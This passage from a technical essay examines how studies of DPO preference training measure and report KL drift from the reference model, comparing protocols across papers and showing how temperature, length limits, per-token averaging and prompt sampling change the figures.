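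Even that has a simpler explanation. On Reddit summaries, quality tends to rise and then fall as the KL grows. At 45 and 69 nats, the DPO models may have been well past their best point, so anything that kept them closer to the reference model could have improved them. A larger β might have been enough, with no extra computation. Song and colleagues report only one value of β, so their results can't rule this out. A fair comparison would require training DPO at several values of β and HyPO at several values of λ, then comparing their win rates at the same KL.

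Nguyen and colleagues varied β. In their setting, a larger β could limit drift, but at β = 0.1, ordinary DPO drifted less than their importance-weighted version and also had a lower win rate. This is an argument for using a better training method rather than simply raising β, but not for adding new samples, since importance weighting doesn't use any.

Song and colleagues did not run the most direct test of this explanation, which would be to apply HyPO's squared-margin penalty, at the same λ, to pairs from the dataset. If the reverse KL fell just as much, the benefit would come from a penalty that doesn't flatten, and new responses would be unnecessary. If it hardly fell, the benefit would come from the new responses.

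## How studies sample and report KL

Comparing HyPO with DPO at the same KL makes sense only if both KL values come from the same procedure. They usually do within one paper, but procedures differ enough between papers to change the measured KL severalfold, and some papers omit most details of their procedure.

### Four protocols side by side

The table compares how four studies measured KL. "Not listed" means that the paper's description of its experiments doesn't give the setting.

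| | Rafailov and colleagues, scaling laws | Song and colleagues | Lee and colleagues, comparison across β | Tang and colleagues, generalised losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the responses | policy | policy | apparently the policy | policy |
| Prompts | held-out Reddit posts | validation Reddit posts | apparently Anthropic test dialogues | not listed |
| Number of prompts | 256 | about 6,450 (300 for the five-epoch runs) | not listed | not listed |
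| Responses per prompt | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Temperature | 1.0 | not listed | 1.0 | not listed |
| Length limit (tokens) | 512 | 53 | 1,024 | not listed |
| Sum or per-token average | sum | sum | not listed | sum |
| Direction | reverse | reverse | not listed | reverse |

Tang and colleagues say they computed win rates on 256 prompts from the training set, but they don't say whether they estimated KL on the same prompts.

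Three other studies each report KL differently. The film-review test in the original DPO paper used the first few tokens of reviews as prompts and reported the reverse KL summed over the tokens of a response. Nguyen and colleagues also used the reverse KL of whole responses, but plotted its square root. Chen and colleagues used a per-token average for online ComPO.

The scale of a plot also affects how large the drift looks. Nguyen and colleagues plotted the square root of KL, and their method stopped drifting at about 5.5, or 30 nats. A policy at 7 would look 27% further away, but its KL would be 49 nats, or 62% higher. Tang and colleagues used logarithmic axes and left out the starting point, where the KL is zero. Neither a square-root nor a logarithmic scale can show a negative estimate, which a small sample can easily produce early in training. Leaving such estimates out makes the early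 drift look larger than it was.

### ε-DPO's frontier

Lee and colleagues trained each of four methods at β = 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, then plotted win rate against KL, a kind of comparison that the HyPO experiments lack. The highest win rates at each level of KL form a frontier, which shows how much quality a method gets for a given amount of drift.

Their own method, ε-DPO, changes β during training. For each pair, it estimates how strongly the policy would favour the chosen response if β were slightly smaller or larger, by moving the policy's logits slightly further from the reference model's or closer to them. If a smaller β would separate the pair better and a larger one worse, the method uses the smaller β for that pair. In the opposite case it uses the larger one, and otherwise keeps the current value. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

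With ε = 0.01, as in these runs, each step can change β by about 1%. If every pair led to a smaller β for 100 steps, β would fall to 37% of its starting value. The β in the settings file would then be a poor guide to how tightly the loss constrained the policy, so a fair comparison requires measuring drift.

The other methods were ordinary DPO and two versions of TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training. One version replaces the reference model with the current policy every 128 steps, and the other blends the two models' weights. All runs used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and Anthropic's dialogues. PairRM, a small model that compares pairs of answers, judged each policy's answers against the chosen responses in the test data.

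Both versions of TR-DPO drifted further than DPO and ε-DPO, and neither matched ε-DPO's win rate at the same KL. The best ε-DPO model also beat the best DPO model. Testing four values of β instead of one makes it less likely that DPO lost only because its β was poorly chosen. But with four models per method and no error bars, small gaps between the curves are weak evidence that one method is better.

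TR-DPO also shows why a paper should name the model from which it measures drift. If the KL were measured from the updated reference model, it would return to zero each time training copied the policy into that model. The high KL values for TR-DPO suggest that Lee and colleagues measured from the original model, which is the right choice here.

Lee and colleagues' other KL plot, which follows Llama 3 during training, is harder to interpret. They label it forward KL and cite the scaling-laws paper, which estimated it from chosen responses. In the Llama 3 runs, the starting model wrote the responses and PairRM ranked them, so an estimate from the chosen ones would probably be too low. Fresh samples from the reference model would avoid this problem, but they don't say which responses they used.

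### KL on responses from the dataset

Some papers state that they measure KL on responses from the dataset. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduced a preference loss without a reference model, which raises the question of how far the policy drifts without one. The paper compared SimPO with DPO by tracking KL on the chosen responses of a held-out set. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* later used the same kind of measure.

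"KL on chosen responses" can refer to two calculations. The simpler one averages the log-ratios of the chosen responses, with the sign reversed, and so has all the problems of a dataset estimate. The other computes the full KL between the two models' next-token distributions at every position in each chosen response. The sum of these values can't be negative, and it includes tokens the dataset never uses.

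The second, full calculation is better. If each response in the four-response example were a single token, it would give the exact reverse KL for policies A and B, even though their log-ratios on the pair are identical. It also needs little extra computation during DPO training, because scoring the pairs already produces both models' next-token distributions.

For longer responses, the calculation along the chosen responses still misses most of the difference between the models once the policy's text departs from the dataset's. Suppose that every chosen response begins with "The". The reference model starts with "The" 90% of the time and "As" 10% of the time, and the policy starts with each half the time, so the first position contributes 0.51 nats. If the models agree on everything after "The" but differ by 30 nats after "As", the reverse KL is 0.51 + 0.5 × 30, or about 15.5 nats. The calculation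 along the chosen responses gives only 0.51 because none of them starts with "As".

In the original *KTO* paper (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the reference point in the loss is in theory the reverse KL. Sampling from the policy at every step would be slow, so the training code estimates the KL from dataset responses. It pairs each prompt with a response to a different prompt in the same batch, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero.

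The result shows whether irrelevant answers have become more or less likely. A policy that learns to stay on topic makes them less likely, so the average is negative and the code records zero, even if the policy has drifted far on the answers it actually gives. This may be harmless inside the loss, where the number only shifts the point at which a response counts as good or bad, but the number shouldn't be used to compare drift.

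### Temperature

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature *T*, software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and a lower one sharpens it.

Evaluations often sample at a temperature below 1 because it tends to give cleaner text. If developers score that text with the models' temperature-1 probabilities, the average log-ratio is not the reverse KL, because the responses come from a sharpened policy μ instead of π_θ. The average is instead KL(μ ‖ π_ref) − KL(μ ‖ π_θ).

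The error can go either way. The table uses the earlier "sky" example, in which training made the likeliest answer more likely, and a second example with two possible answers, in which training made the likeliest answer less likely:

| | "Sky" example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest answer, reference model | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Likeliest answer, policy | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Average log-ratio at temperature 1 (the reverse KL) | 0.095 | 0.154 |
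| Average log-ratio at temperature 0.5 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Log-ratio of the likeliest answer alone | 0.29 | −0.25 |

In the "sky" example, halving the temperature nearly triples the result. In the second example, it makes the expected value negative, so more samples wouldn't help. Ren and Sutherland found that DPO tends to concentrate probability on tokens that were already likely, which suggests that a low temperature will exaggerate DPO's drift more often than hide it.

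Developers can also apply the lower temperature to both models when scoring. This gives a true KL between the two sharpened models, which is 0.14 nats in the "sky" example at temperature 0.5. That figure could be more useful for a product that always runs at that temperature, but readers can't compare it with a KL at temperature 1. Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before each draw, causes the same mismatch between sampling and scoring unless the scoring accounts for it.

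### Length limits

A study that limits responses to *L* tokens measures the KL between the two models' distributions over the first *L* tokens. Each later position would add zero or more to the expected sum, so the limit can only lower the KL or leave it unchanged.

The limit on sample length could greatly change the KL measured for the same model on summaries of Reddit posts. Rafailov and colleagues allowed 512 tokens and Song and colleagues allowed 53, both with Pythia models. Park and colleagues found that DPO models wrote summaries of roughly 76 tokens, about twice as long as those in the data. A 53-token limit would remove the last 23 tokens of such a summary. Song and colleagues' smaller DPO model drifted by at least 0.85 nats per token, so at that rate the missing tokens would add about 20 nats to the 45 they reported.

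A short limit on response length is reasonable if the model will have the same limit in use. Otherwise, readers can use the share of responses that reach the limit to judge how much the measurement may have missed. If few responses reach it, the limit hardly matters unless those responses have drifted unusually far.

The sum should include the end token when the policy produces one. In the earlier example, a single stopping decision added 1.76 nats. Code that ignores end tokens would count only the cases where the policy continues, which would raise the contribution to 1.98 nats.

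### Sums and per-token averages

Some researchers divide KL by response length because longer responses have more positions at which the model can drift. The two ways of doing this can give results with opposite signs.

Chen and colleagues divide each response's log-ratio by its own length, then average over responses. They point out that the expected value of this statistic can be negative. Suppose that the reference model gives equal probability to a 10-token answer and a 100-token answer, and the policy gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The log-ratios are −0.92 and +0.47, so the reverse KL is 0.19 nats. Dividing each log-ratio by its length first gives

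$$0.2 \times \frac{-0.92}{10} + 0.8 \times \frac{0.47}{100} = -0.015$$

The short answer's negative log-ratio counts ten times as much per nat as the long answer's positive one. This error could realistically occur, since DPO often makes answers longer. Online ComPO shrinks the step only when the statistic is above a positive threshold, so a policy that drifted this way would keep training with the full step size.

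The alternative is to add up all the log-ratios and divide by the total number of tokens. In the example the average length under the policy is 82 tokens, so the result is 0.19/82, or 0.0024 nats per token. With enough samples, this version can't be negative, because it approaches the reverse KL divided by the average length.

Even a correct per-token figure answers a different question from the sum. Consider two policies that both have a reverse KL of 40 nats. One writes 50-token responses and the other writes 400-token responses, and in both the drift is spread evenly:

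| | 50-token responses | 400-token responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL of the whole response (nats) | 40 | 40 |
| Per token (nats) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Typical increase in a token's probability | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Reverse KL with a 50-token limit (nats) | 40 | 5 |

A typical response from either policy is about 2 × 10¹⁷ times more likely under that policy than under the reference model. But the first policy has drifted far more per token. At the same rate, its KL over a 400-token response would be 320 nats.

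The RLHF objective penalizes the sum, so the sum is the natural measure for testing whether DPO respects that penalty. The per-token figure is better for comparing policies that write at different lengths, if the drift is fairly even. If the 400-token policy had 30 of its 40 nats in the first ten tokens, the average of 0.10 would describe almost no part of the response. A 50-token limit would then give about 31 nats, not the 5 that the average implies. Reporting the sum with the average length lets readers calculate the pooled per-token figure.

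### Which prompts, and how many

A KL estimate describes the policy only on the kind of prompts used to compute it. Training prompts are a poor choice because the DPO loss, which penalizes large margins, has acted on them directly. Drift on new prompts could therefore be larger, or it could be smaller if several passes through the data changed the policy mainly on the training prompts. Finding out requires measuring KL on both kinds of prompts.

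Measuring KL on held-out prompts from the same dataset shows how far the policy has drifted on new prompts of that kind, but not on other kinds. A policy trained on Reddit summaries might drift very little on new Reddit posts and a great deal on programming questions. Averaging over a mixed set of prompts can hide this difference. If the KL is 5 nats on 95% of prompts and 200 nats on the other 5%, the average is about 15 nats, which is typical of neither group. Reporting a few percentiles alongside the average would reveal the split.

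For ordinary responses, a few hundred samples are enough to estimate KL. If log-ratios follow a normal distribution, as assumed earlier, their variance is twice the KL. At 45 nats, the standard deviation is 9.5, so the standard error is 0.6 nats with 256 responses and 0.12 with 6,450. Real responses probably vary more, partly because prompts differ. In Song and colleagues' table, KL varied between training runs with standard deviations of 1.3 to 4.2 nats. They used thousands of validation posts, so sampling error was probably a small part of that variation. Adding training runs would have improved their comparison more than adding prompts.

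The normal assumption fails if the policy occasionally produces degenerate text. Suppose 199 in 200 responses have a log-ratio of 20, and one in 200 is degenerate, with a log-ratio of 600. The reverse KL is 22.9 nats. With 256 responses, there is a 28% chance that none is degenerate, and the estimate is then exactly 20 with no sign of a problem. With 6,450 responses, about 32 would be degenerate and the standard error would be 0.5 nats. Lower-variance estimators reduce ordinary noise but can't correct for a kind of response that is missing from the sample.

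For a fixed number of responses, one response to each of many prompts usually gives the most precise average. Suppose the standard deviation is 15 nats between prompts and 10 nats between responses to the same prompt. One response to each of 256 prompts gives a standard error of 1.1 nats, and four responses to each of 64 prompts give 2.0. Several responses per prompt are useful mainly for finding the prompts on which the model has drifted most. Developers should use the same prompts at every checkpoint so that differences between prompts aren't mistaken for changes in the policy.

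### What a comparable figure needs

For readers to compare a KL value with one from another paper, the report needs to give:

- the checkpoint and the exact reference model;
- the direction of the KL, and which model wrote the responses;
- the source and number of prompts, whether training included them, and the number of responses per prompt;
- the temperature and any top-p setting, for both sampling and scoring;
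- the length limit, the average length and the share of responses that reached the limit;
- whether the figure is a sum or a per-token average, and how the authors computed the average;
- the standard error over prompts and the spread over training runs.

A study can report all of this in a sentence or two, as in this invented example: "Reverse KL from the SFT model was 41 nats per response (standard error 0.8), estimated from one response to each of 512 held-out posts. We sampled and scored at temperature 1 without top-p; the average length was 74 tokens, and 1% of responses reached the 512-token limit." The example leaves out only the spread over training runs, which can't be measured without more runs.

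Releasing the log-ratio and length of every response would be better still, because other researchers could then compute either kind of average and look for extreme cases. To check the code, researchers can run the whole procedure with an untrained copy of the reference model as the policy. Every log-ratio should be zero, apart from rounding. If not, the two models may be running in software that computes probabilities slightly differently, or the code may be scoring different tokens.

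Measuring KL takes little computation compared with DPO training. For one preference pair, a DPO step runs the policy forwards and backwards on two responses and the reference model forwards on both. A backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about eight forward passes. Measuring KL on one response takes about three, one to generate the response and one for each model to score it. If the responses are of similar length, measuring KL on 256 of them takes about as much arithmetic as training on 96 pairs, which is less than a single batch in Rafailov and colleagues' runs. Ten such measurements would add about 1% to the computation for an epoch of 92,000 pairs.

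Generation takes longer than this suggests because the model has to produce tokens one after another. HyPO's running times allow a rough estimate, assuming it generated two responses per prompt. On summaries, with about 93,000 prompts, HyPO took about three hours longer than DPO on four GPUs, or around 15 seconds per 256 responses. On chat, with about 61,000 prompts, it took 15 hours longer on eight A100 GPUs, or just under two minutes per 256 responses. At the chat rate, generating 256 responses at each of ten checkpoints in a three-hour DPO run would take about 20 minutes. These estimates include the time HyPO spent training on the new responses, which a measurement doesn't need.

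Many developers already generate responses at each checkpoint to measure win rates. Rafailov and colleagues used the same 256 prompts and the same sampling settings for win rate, length and KL. If the sampling temperature is 1, adding a KL estimate takes only two more scoring passes per response.
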